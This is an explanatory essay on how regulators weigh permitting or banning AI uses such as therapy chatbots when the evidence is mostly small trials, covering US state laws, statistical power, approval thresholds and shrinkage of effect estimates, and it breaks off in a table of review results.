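# Permitting or banning an AI use when the evidence for its benefits is mostly small laboratory studies

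## The decision and the evidence a regulator usually has

The maker of a new medicine runs trials, and an agency reviews them before patients get the drug. Many AI products reach the public without these steps. A company can sell a chatbot as soon as it works, so the regulator, which may be a ministry, a state legislature or a health agency, often starts work when the product already has users. The regulator has to judge an AI use, meaning a kind of system doing a particular job for particular people, such as a chatbot that offers therapy to adults with depression or software that guesses a worker's mood from a camera image.

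At that point, the evidence for the product is usually a handful of small studies. Mental health chatbots are a well-documented example. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, found 26 studies of chatbots that compose their own replies instead of choosing from a script, and could pool the results of 14. On average, the chatbots helped a little. But the average course lasted 3.6 weeks, half of the 26 studies focused on students, and 20 recruited people outside clinical care. Of the 44 effects in the pooled result, 37 had no follow-up to show whether the improvement lasted.

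The evidence for older chatbots is similar. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, describes one that covered 32 trials. The smallest trial had 19 participants, and five lasted a day or less. *AI conversational agents as population health infrastructure* reports that almost no study follows people beyond a few months, so it is unclear whether the early gains are partly due to novelty.

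A regulator also has scattered reports of harm. Senator Steve Padilla's office wrote in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* that researchers found some AI toys would talk in depth about sexually explicit topics. Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing the company of hurting children and deceiving adults through its chatbot. Reports like these can show that a harm happens but not at what rate, because nobody knows how many people used the product or how many would have come to the same harm without it.

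A regulator who wants two more years of data will probably have to decide without it, because people want an answer sooner. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) reports nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in US states that year, and New York's governor signed a chatbot bill during her re-election campaign.

### Two mistakes, and why waiting can be either

A regulator can go wrong in two ways. A *wrong ban* prohibits a use whose actual benefits exceed its actual harms, and a *wrong permission* allows a use whose actual harms exceed its actual benefits. A regulator who reads the evidence carefully and reasons well can still make either mistake if the evidence is poor.

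Both mistakes hurt people. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that over 70% of people with mental disorders get no professional treatment, so wrongly banning a therapy chatbot could take away the only help some of them would have had. Wrongly permitting one injures some users directly and may keep others from seeking better care. Officials are pushed towards banning because people harmed by a chatbot can be identified and may sue, while people who would have recovered with a banned one never find out. Industry pushes towards permission, and has often done so by asking for more proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation.

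Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the regulator's position an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They are writing about the risks of general-purpose AI, but a regulator who lacks good evidence of benefits faces the same dilemma.

Waiting amounts to permission without conditions if the product is already on sale, and to a ban if the law requires a licence first. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, two scholars of technology governance, make the general point in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*: "Not acting is not just a pause but a decision". They are just as wary of acting in a hurry. In the early days of steam trains, they write, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles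 an hour and neglected the exploding pressure vessels.

Their answer is that a regulator can change a rule when it learns more. This is true, but they concede that institutions prefer stability and that rules tend to persist after the evidence has changed. Their answer also assumes that new evidence will appear, and often it won't unless somebody is required to produce it. For that reason, Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise recommend "evidence-generating policy". The report covers the most capable AI models, but the case for such a policy is at least as strong for a therapy chatbot, where the missing evidence would come from an ordinary field trial that researchers already know how to run.

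### What a regulator can do

The choice is wider than yes or no. From mildest to strictest, the options are roughly these:

1. Leave the use alone. General law still applies: the eight states suing OpenAI rely on ordinary consumer protection statutes.
2. Impose disclosure duties. The provider has to tell users or the authorities certain things and can otherwise carry on. Utah, as Bommasani and colleagues note, requires chatbots in a variety of settings to identify themselves as artificial.
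3. Permit the use with conditions. Under a California law of September 2026, which Levy describes, chatbot developers must assess the risk to children, show how they tried to remove it and submit to an independent audit.
4. Allow a limited trial, with few users, close supervision and a duty to report what happens. Utah has let AI systems handle some prescriptions in pilots of this kind.
5. Declare a moratorium, which is a ban meant from the start to be temporary. California has banned toys that contain companion chatbots until 1 January 2031, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), a summary of the bill.
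6. Ban the use permanently, with no end date. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, counts seven US states with a ban of that name.

The order of these options is only rough. An audit that costs more than a small firm earns in effect bans small firms. New York's law combines two of the options by leaving companion chatbots on the market but forbidding a dozen "unsafe" features when the user is under 18. A "permanent" ban lasts until a legislature undoes it, whereas a moratorium expires by itself.

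### One small trial, read slowly

Suppose a company has built a therapy chatbot for adults with depression and has run a single trial with 60 volunteers, half of whom used the chatbot for a few weeks while the other half went without. At the end, the chatbot group's depression scores were 0.60 standard deviations better than the other group's, and the researchers recorded no serious harm in either group. The company wants to sell the chatbot to the public, and a state has to choose among the six options.

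The 0.60 is an *effect size*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. Researchers use it because questionnaires have different scales. If the standard deviation on this questionnaire is 5 points, an effect size of 0.60 means that chatbot users scored 3 points better on average than the other group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

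The company drew lots to decide who got the chatbot, which makes this a *randomised trial*. If the volunteers had chosen for themselves, the keenest might have picked the chatbot, and keen people may recover faster anyway. Drawing lots removes that explanation, but it doesn't stop volunteers in the group without the chatbot from opening a different one on their phones, or the company from updating its model halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists both among the threats particular to trials of AI.

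With only 30 people per group, a second trial run the same way with 60 other volunteers would give a different number by chance alone. The *standard error* measures how far such results typically differ from the true effect. For two equal groups of n people it is roughly √(2/n), which here is √(2/30), or about 0.26. Groups four times as large would halve it.

The 95% *confidence interval* extends about two standard errors either side of the result, and for this trial it runs from about 0.1 to about 1.1. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. So the trial is compatible with a chatbot that does almost nothing and with one that works extremely well.

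*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial of a given size will detect an effect that exists. If the chatbot's true effect is 0.30, the average that Zhang and colleagues found, a trial with 30 people per group would give a statistically significant result (one whose confidence interval excludes zero) only about one time in five. The company would need about 175 people per group to detect that effect four times in five. Rare harms are even harder to detect, because a trial in which none of 30 users is seriously injured provides very little evidence about an injury that affects one user in a thousand.

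Real trials have the same problem. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a recent trial, compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and a control group. So many participants dropped out that the researchers had to recruit a second time. They reached their planned sample but still thought that detecting smaller effects would probably take more people.

A trial can also have *internal validity* without *external validity*, meaning that its result is correct for its participants but does not hold for other people or settings. The chatbot may have helped the 30 volunteers, who answered an advertisement and knew that a research team was watching. The trial did not test whether it would help people in the *field*, the ordinary setting where they would use it alone, late at night, some of them in crisis.

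Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give a medical example. Software can detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with high accuracy, and there are good biological reasons to trust the result. This supports using the software for detection, but another study is needed to determine whether it should guide treatment in a particular clinic, with that clinic's cameras and patients. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a regulator should permit reliance on AI only for uses the evidence supports.

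*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating a result without overstating it. For the invented chatbot, the statement would read roughly as follows: among 60 volunteers, a few weeks' access to this version of the chatbot improved depression scores by an estimated 0.60 standard deviations (0.1 to 1.1), compared with no chatbot, and any wider claim needs more evidence.

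### Why the evidence takes this form

Laboratory studies, meaning tests under conditions the researchers control, are cheap and quick. A few dozen volunteers with web browsers can be enough, and one of the trials that Zhang and colleagues pooled had people use a chatbot for 20 minutes. A field trial needs clinics, staff, consent procedures and months of follow-up. In clinical AI, many studies involve no patients. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, a systematic review, found mostly model-development and benchmark studies, many of them on simulated or hand-picked cases. Such cases may make a system look better than it would in routine care.

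Products also change before trials finish. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* tested models in late November and early December 2023, was published in January 2025, and acknowledges that the models had changed considerably by then. That study used an exam, so it had no patients to recruit or follow. A field trial with a year of follow-up can easily end up describing a version that is no longer sold. Old results are still useful, but they may understate or overstate how well the newer model works, since it may give better advice and may also fail in ways the old one did not.

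Developers have the strongest reason to pay for studies of their own products, and often nobody else offers to. *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery*, a review published in 2026, found that financial ties between researchers and the companies behind the tools were "overwhelmingly common", although public grants had paid for all the studies in the academic half of the review. Four further studies examined a phone app called reSET-O. Its maker, Pear Therapeutics, or a partner company paid for each of them, and all four reported positive outcomes.

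Company funding does not make a result false, and most of the researchers in that review reported safeguards, such as keeping the funder out of the study. But funding does affect which results a regulator sees, because a company can run three trials and publish only the best one without misreporting any of them. A regulator assessing the hypothetical chatbot can at least ask the company for a list of every trial it has started, including unfinished ones.

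## Defining the use, the alternative and the burden of proof

Even if the company hands over the full list of its trials, the state can't decide what to do about the chatbot until it has settled what its rule will cover, what to compare the chatbot with, and whether the company must prove benefit or the state must prove harm. Trials can't settle these questions, and the answer to any one of them can reverse the decision.

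### What the state bans cover

The seven states on Ruder's list are Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), published on an app maker's website two weeks earlier, lists six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. The Professions Cloud's guide for therapists, *State AI Therapy Laws in 2026* (2026), also groups Utah with the others. The lists differ partly because a ban can mean different things. A state can forbid anyone to treat people with an AI, forbid anyone to call an AI a therapist, or forbid therapists to leave parts of their work to an AI unsupervised.

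The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, explicitly including therapy through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. A licensed therapist may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but needs the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes the session. The therapist may not let AI hold a therapeutic conversation with a client or make treatment decisions on its own. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it, but it may not "detect emotions or mental states", even if the therapist reviews the results.

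Nevada's AB 406 took effect on 1 July 2025. According to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), it bans offering AI systems designed to do the work of mental health professionals, bans representing that an AI can do that work, and limits how clinicians use AI. Under the Nevada Legislature's *AB406* (2025), an AI provider may not state or imply that its system can provide professional mental health care, and may not knowingly program the system to imply it, so the chatbot's own words can put the company in breach. The rule seems aimed at cases like one in CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026), where a chatbot character called "Psychologist" presents itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening". If a user had written such a character, a court might have to decide whether the company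 "knowingly" caused the claim. According to Adams (2025), in *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?*, Nevada's public schools may not use AI in place of counsellors, psychologists or social workers, and the maximum civil penalty is $15,000.

California came close to joining these states. SB 903, which borrowed the Illinois act's title, passed the Assembly 74–1 and the Senate 40–0, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Although both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, overrides are rare, according to GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), and California was not on Ruder's list six weeks later.

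The bill was looser than the Illinois act. It would have banned advertising a companion chatbot as a therapist, but it would have let an AI talk to patients therapeutically if a licensed professional reviewed and approved what it did, or if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared it for that use and it met federal privacy rules. Three weeks before the veto, Newsom had signed the law that requires audits of companion chatbots for child safety. That law also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, sue the company (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

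In Illinois, the company behind the invented chatbot can't offer it as therapy. It might delete the word "depression" from its website and sell the same software as a self-help companion, since the act exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. It is arguable whether an interactive chatbot counts as self-help material, because the act defines therapy to include services that "improve" mental health. SB 903 dropped that word and covered only diagnosis and treatment. The status of general-purpose chatbots is also unclear, since many people tell them about their problems although nobody sells them as therapists.

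Other laws may apply to a product that escapes a ban this way. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve states' laws on chatbots that people talk to over time. These laws broadly require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, safeguard minors and have a protocol for users in crisis, and they forbid misleading claims about licensed services. But only Colorado and Rhode Island are on both this list and Ruder's. In Illinois or Nevada, a company that drops the word "therapy" may escape the ban without falling under a companion law.

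The evidence a state needs depends on what it bans. To justify a ban on calling a chatbot a therapist, it has to show that the label misleads people, which does not require a clinical trial. To justify a ban on the treatment itself, it needs reason to think that people are worse off with the chatbot than without it.

A law's scope also affects whether researchers can gather better evidence. SB 903 exempted research by academic and nonprofit institutions, but not companies' own trials. The Illinois act has no research exemption, so researchers there would have to argue that enrolling 60 volunteers in a study is not offering therapy "to the public".

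### Compared with what

The invented trial compared the chatbot with no chatbot, so its result of 0.60 applies only to that comparison. Suppose a course with a human therapist would have improved the same people's scores by 0.80 compared with no help. The chatbot would then be 0.60 better than no help and 0.20 worse than a therapist, and a legislator could truthfully quote either figure.

Many trials of therapy use a waiting list as the control group, whose members get the treatment after the study ends. People who know that help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere and then do worse than people who were promised nothing, which makes the treatment look better than it is. Many real patients are also on waiting lists. A chatbot could help them until a therapist is free, but it could harm them if they feel slightly better and give up their place.

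The right comparison depends on what users would do without the chatbot. If a share *s* of them would otherwise have seen a therapist, everyone gains the chatbot's 0.60 and that share loses the therapist's 0.80, so the average gain from having the chatbot on the market is 0.60 − 0.80*s*. This is positive when *s* is below 75%. If the chatbot's true effect is only 0.30, the average for such chatbots, the break-even share falls to about 38%.

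If the chatbot's users were typical of people with mental disorders, over 70% of whom are estimated to get no professional treatment, *s* would be 30% or less. At 30%, the gain is 0.36 if the chatbot's effect is 0.60, and 0.06 if its effect is 0.30. But users may well not be typical, because someone who seeks out a therapy chatbot is already looking for help and might otherwise have found a human therapist. Fewer users would be giving up a therapist in areas with too few providers, where nearly a third of Californians live, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office.

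The alternative to a banned therapy chatbot is often another chatbot. Padilla's office cites a Harvard Business Review report that lists therapy and companionship among the most popular uses of ChatGPT. If people who can't buy the therapy chatbot use a general one instead, the state needs to know how the two compare, and a trial against an untreated control group doesn't measure that.

People on opposite sides of the debate tend to compare AI therapy with different alternatives. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law may deny residents a safe and effective treatment. That compares the chatbot with no treatment, and it assumes the safety and effectiveness that small trials have yet to establish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators,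 acknowledges that the care system is overburdened but raises the concern that people rely on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight. It seems to compare the chatbot with a supervised professional.

Whichever comparison the regulator picks, it should use the same one for benefits and harms. A regulator can easily credit the chatbot with a benefit of 0.60 over no help and then condemn it for missing a warning sign that a good therapist would have caught, even though many users would realistically have had nobody there to notice the sign.

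### Who has to prove what

A state can let people sell a product until somebody shows it is harmful, as with most software, or keep it off the market until the developer shows it is beneficial, as with medicines. When evidence is limited, neither side can prove much, so whoever bears the burden of proof usually loses. If the invented trial is the only evidence, the chatbot goes on sale if the state has to prove harm, and probably stays off the market if the company has to prove benefit.

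SB 903 would have put part of this burden on developers by requiring them to satisfy the FDA before their chatbots could treat patients without a professional's review. Even then, a developer might not have needed a new trial showing that its chatbot helps patients, because the FDA can clear a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

The Illinois act gives developers no way to overcome its ban with evidence. A chatbot that beat human therapists in a dozen large trials still could not legally act as a therapist there until the legislature changed the law. Strong versions of the precautionary principle also put the burden of proof on the developer, but they allow the developer to meet it.

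### What a 5% threshold is worth when studies are cheap

A state that asks developers for proof also has to decide how much evidence is enough. The usual standard is statistical significance, which a product with no effect reaches by chance 5% of the time. In half of those cases the product would look harmful, so the chance of wrongly passing it is 2.5%, but the argument below is the same with either figure.

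The economist Aleksey Tetenov, in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016), and Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan and colleagues, in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), studied how such a threshold affects a developer who knows more about the product than the regulator does. Say a study costs C, a pass brings a profit of R, and a useless product passes with probability α. A developer who tests a useless product can expect to gain

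αR − C,

which is positive whenever α is greater than C/R. To discourage developers from trying their luck, the regulator has to set the false-pass rate no higher than the study's cost divided by the profit.

Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval would bring $100 million. To deter developers of useless products from running trials, the false-pass rate has to be below 10%. At the usual 5%, such a developer would spend $10 million for an expected return of $5 million.

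Suppose instead that a laboratory study costs $50,000 and the profit is $50 million, which is closer to the position of a company testing a chatbot on a few dozen volunteers. The false-pass rate then has to be below 0.1% to make testing a useless product unprofitable. At 5%, the company spends $50,000 for an expected return of $2.5 million, so it would profit on average from testing every useless product it has. It would also profit on average from testing the same one repeatedly, since twenty studies would cost $1 million and give a 64% chance of at least one pass.

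When studies are cheap, the 5% threshold does little to keep out useless products. A company that expected to fail would not pay for an expensive trial, so the decision to run one gives the regulator some evidence that the company expects to succeed. The decision to run a $50,000 study gives the regulator almost no such evidence.

In the invented trial, with 30 people per group, a useless chatbot would have about a 1% chance of producing a result as favourable as 0.60. The trial therefore passes at 5% but fails at 0.1%, which would have required an effect of about 0.80. A company with a good product can still meet the stricter standard by running a larger trial. If the true effect is 0.30, a trial with about 345 people per group, instead of the 175 needed at 5%, would pass four times in five. Alternatively, the state could ask for two separate successful trials. A useless product with a 2.5%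 chance of passing each trial would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

The regulator can also reduce the profit from passing. If the company can earn only $1 million from a limited first permission, a $50,000 study and a 5% threshold are just enough to remove the incentive. Bates and his co-authors develop a version of this idea in which the developer's gain depends on the strength of the evidence.

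These calculations rest on three strong assumptions. The first is that the developer knows the product is useless and cares only about expected profit. Many developers sincerely believe in their products, and no threshold of this kind deters someone who expects to pass. The second is that a useless product that passes earns as much as a good one. In practice, customers might leave or sue, which would lower R and make the 0.1% threshold stricter than necessary. The third is that a company can't sell without a pass. In most places it can, so the study is only advertising.

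Another assumption, that the stated false-pass rate is accurate, favours the company. Volunteers who know they have the chatbot may report feeling better because they hoped to. A useless product would then pass much more often than the threshold implies, and a regulator that lowered the threshold without fixing the study design would gain less than it expects.

Finally, C/R is only the threshold that deters bluffing. It doesn't reflect how much good a helpful product does or how much damage a bad one does. A 0.1% threshold would wrongly ban some helpful chatbots whose makers can't pay for a larger trial.

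### What evidence reaches regulators

US federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence cited in these comments. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information, all strongly related to AI, from 10 agencies. They removed duplicates, mass mailings, and comments under two pages, which came mostly from individuals. They then used language models to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

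Businesses were the largest group of commenters but cited relatively little. Comments of the same length from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Preprints, papers not yet peer-reviewed when cited, made up 41.9% of all citations to research. Of the distinct preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. When businesses cited their own work, 64% of those citations were to preprints, though this is based on only 117 citations.

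Tran and colleagues think these figures conflict with the industry's calls for "evidence-based" policy and, like Casper and colleagues, suspect that such calls serve to delay regulation. The suspicion is reasonable, but citation counts can't confirm it. A comment can cite few sources and still be right, and some of the websites may be companies' own technical reports. The researchers also sorted studies by publication status, not design, so we can't tell from the figures how many were small laboratory studies.

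It is also unclear how much the comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. State legislatures, which passed the therapy bans, gather evidence in other ways.

Some of the most useful evidence about a therapy chatbot would be in the company's records of how many people used it, how many stopped, how many mentioned suicide and what the chatbot replied. Outside commenters don't have these records, and a company that is allowed to sell its product until somebody proves harm has little reason to submit them.

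## Judging what the small studies show

The invented trial's result of 0.60 is probably too high, even if the company has been completely honest, because small trials that find a significant benefit usually overstate it.

### Why successful small trials overstate the benefit

The invented trial's standard error is about 0.26, and a result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. So in a trial of this size, a measured benefit isn't significant unless it is at least 0.51.

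Suppose the chatbot's true effect is 0.20. The trial will then find a significant benefit only if chance raises its estimate by 0.31 or more, which happens about 12% of the time (the trial's power). Any significant benefit it found would be at least 2.5 times the true effect. On average, these significant estimates would be about 0.63, roughly three times the true effect.

If 100 companies each had a chatbot with a true effect of 0.20 and tested it in a 60-person trial, about 12 would find a significant benefit. If only those 12 published, a regulator who read every published trial would find an average effect of 0.63, even though each of the 12 had reported its own trial truthfully.

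Real medical trials are often this weak. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) used results from 23,747 trials in the Cochrane database of medical reviews to estimate that the median trial had a power of only 13% to detect its treatment's true effect. When a trial with that power reaches significance, it overstates the effect by a factor of 2.9 on average. Van Zwet and his colleagues attribute the low power to most treatments doing less than their developers hoped, not to bad planning. Most researchers plan for a power of 80% or 90% to detect the effect they hope for.

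If small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, the published small trials will show larger effects than the large ones. Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, looked for this pattern in trials of mental health chatbots and found it for depression but not for anxiety. They warn that their test for it is less accurate when results vary as much between trials as these did.

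Selection can also happen inside one company. If the true effect is 0.20 and the company runs three trials of 60 people and publishes the best, the published result will average about 0.42. Selection can happen inside one trial too. If a company tests a useless chatbot on ten unrelated outcomes, such as sleep, stress and loneliness, there is a 22% chance that at least one will show a significant benefit. Real outcomes overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a company that chooses its headline result after seeing the data is still more likely to report a benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several institutions, guarded against this by registering its hypotheses beforehand and publishing its data and code. A regulator can compare a registration with the final paper in an afternoon.

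### Weak comparisons and convenient measures

Weak comparisons, such as waiting lists, can make a chatbot look more effective than it is, and research on university students gives a little evidence of how much. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review published in October 2026, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations compared with no treatment or an undemanding alternative, but showed no reliable benefit compared with another conversational program. The first result is based on only three comparisons and the second on two, and the interval around the second is so wide that it is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

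Sohn's team found no significant difference between trials that used waiting lists, information leaflets or more active controls. Waiting lists may matter less than sceptics think, or the trials may differ too much in other ways for a difference to show up.

Trials with weak comparison groups can't support strong conclusions. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes a review of 18 trials, which most often compared chatbots with waiting lists (five trials) or books (four). The researchers who pooled the trials concluded that chatbots help about as much as face-to-face therapy over a short period. But none of the comparison groups received face-to-face therapy, so the researchers must have used results from other studies with other patients.

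The outcome measure matters as much as the comparison. People whom a chatbot teaches to "reframe" gloomy thoughts will score well on a questionnaire about how often they reframe, even if none of them is less depressed. A developer who writes the questionnaire can introduce this bias without noticing. Most therapy chatbot trials avoid the problem. Of the 39 that Sohn's team reviewed, 23 used the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on which people rate nine symptoms of depression.

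Even with a standard questionnaire, volunteers' hopes can affect the results, because they know whether they have the chatbot and they rate themselves. The reviewers judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, most often because of how the researchers measured the outcome. Researchers can study the effect of belief by varying what participants believe, though few developers' trials are that careful. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave 263 adults feedback from an AI or a human and misled some of them about which it was.

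### From 0.60 to 0.34

A regulator can correct for luck by combining the trial's result with what it believed before the trial. Statisticians call that earlier belief a *prior*, and they call moving a noisy result towards it *shrinkage*.

Suppose the state thinks that the true effects of interventions like this one are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.30. About two-thirds of them would then lie between −0.30 and 0.30, and about 2% would exceed 0.60. The calculation has four steps:

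1. Square the prior's standard deviation, which gives 0.30² = 0.09. This is how much true effects vary.
2. Square the trial's standard error, which gives about 0.067. This is how much chance moves the result.
3. Divide the first number by the sum of both: 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.067) = 0.57. This is the share of the result to keep.
4. Multiply: 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34.

The state's best estimate of the chatbot's effect under trial conditions is 0.34. The 95% range runs from about −0.04 to 0.73, and there is about a 4% chance that the chatbot makes people worse. If the company had measured 0.60 in a larger trial, with 120 people per group, the same prior would reduce the estimate only to 0.51.

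The 0.30 is an assumption, but large collections of trials can show whether it is reasonable. Results vary between trials partly because true effects vary and partly because of chance. Statisticians know how large the chance part is, so they can subtract it and estimate how much the true effects vary. Van Zwet's team built a prior from the Cochrane trials this way. Their method measures each effect in standard errors, so it fits a trial of any size. The invented result is 2.3 standard errors from zero, and their prior shrinks it to about 0.40.

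*A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020), by van Zwet and the statistician Andrew Gelman, compares priors from psychology and from medical trials. The 178 medical trials all tested a treatment against a placebo in phase 3, the last stage before approval. These treatments had already passed earlier tests, so the medical prior shrinks results much less than the psychology prior does. It shrinks a result on the edge of significance by a factor of 1.15.

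| Prior | What remains of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Cochrane trials of all kinds, from van Zwet and colleagues | 0.40 |
| Centred on 0.30, standard deviation 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Phase 3 placebo trials | just over 0.50 |

The company will want to use the bottom row, and it could argue that a therapy chatbot starts with some evidence behind it because therapy already works when humans deliver it. But phase 3 drugs have survived years of earlier trials, and this chatbot has had only one trial. The fourth row is more tempting because 0.30 is the average that Zhang and colleagues found for such chatbots. But that average comes from published trials, so the same selection has probably inflated it.

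Critics of the method question whether a new chatbot trial should be treated as if it came from the same population as trials of surgery and blood pressure pills. The three statisticians expect this objection. They offer the method as a supplement to other analyses and suggest that someone with good reasons for optimism can treat its answer as a lower bound on the chance of success. That seems right, and it's also why a state should fix its prior before it sees a result and use the same one for every applicant. Otherwise, an official could choose the prior afterwards to get almost any answer between 0.15 and 0.50.

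Shrinkage corrects only for chance and assumes that the trial has no bias. Suppose volunteers with the chatbot rated themselves 0.15 better just because they hoped it would work. The state would need to subtract that first, leaving 0.45, and then shrink the result to 0.26. Nobody knows the right number to subtract, but 0.34 is probably too high for a trial with an untreated control group.

### What the therapy chatbot trials found

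The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College in the US has been developing since 2019. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, 2025) used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest were on a waiting list. The Therabot group did better than the waiting-list group on all three conditions, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

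According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about eating. These percentages measure change from before the trial, and people on the waiting list also improved. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group. Because people without the chatbot improved more than half as much, a regulator who attributes the full 51% reduction in depression symptoms to Therabot overstates its effect roughly twofold.

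Therabot's result is still strong. The published effect size for depression is about 0.85 to 0.90, and the trial was big enough that luck explains little of it. The prior that shrank the invented chatbot's effect from 0.60 to 0.34 would leave Therabot's at 0.65 to 0.70. The remaining doubts are about bias, since the developers ran the trial, the participants rated their own symptoms and the comparison group was on a waiting list. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), lead researcher Michael Heinz called the results very promising but thought no generative system was ready to work in mental health on its own.

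A longer trial of a different kind of chatbot found no clear benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which 400 pregnant women and new parents from racial and ethnic minorities in the US got either a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book. After a year, the chatbot group's depression scores were 0.23 points better, with an interval from 1.05 points better to 0.59 points worse. Anxiety scores hardly differed either. The interval rules out a benefit of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This chatbot wasn't built as a therapist and the researchers didn't select people who were depressed, so the trial can't show that therapy chatbots fail. But it had six times as many participants as the invented trial, and it shows that a year-long trial of this size is feasible.

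Several teams pooled the existing trials in 2026. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covered only chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of chatbots that compose their own replies. In the table, a positive number means the chatbot group did better, and the brackets hold the 95% interval.

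| Review | Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 39, all kinds of chatbot | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10, cognitive behavioural therapy | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |
| The review that Yesil summarises | 20, generative | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |

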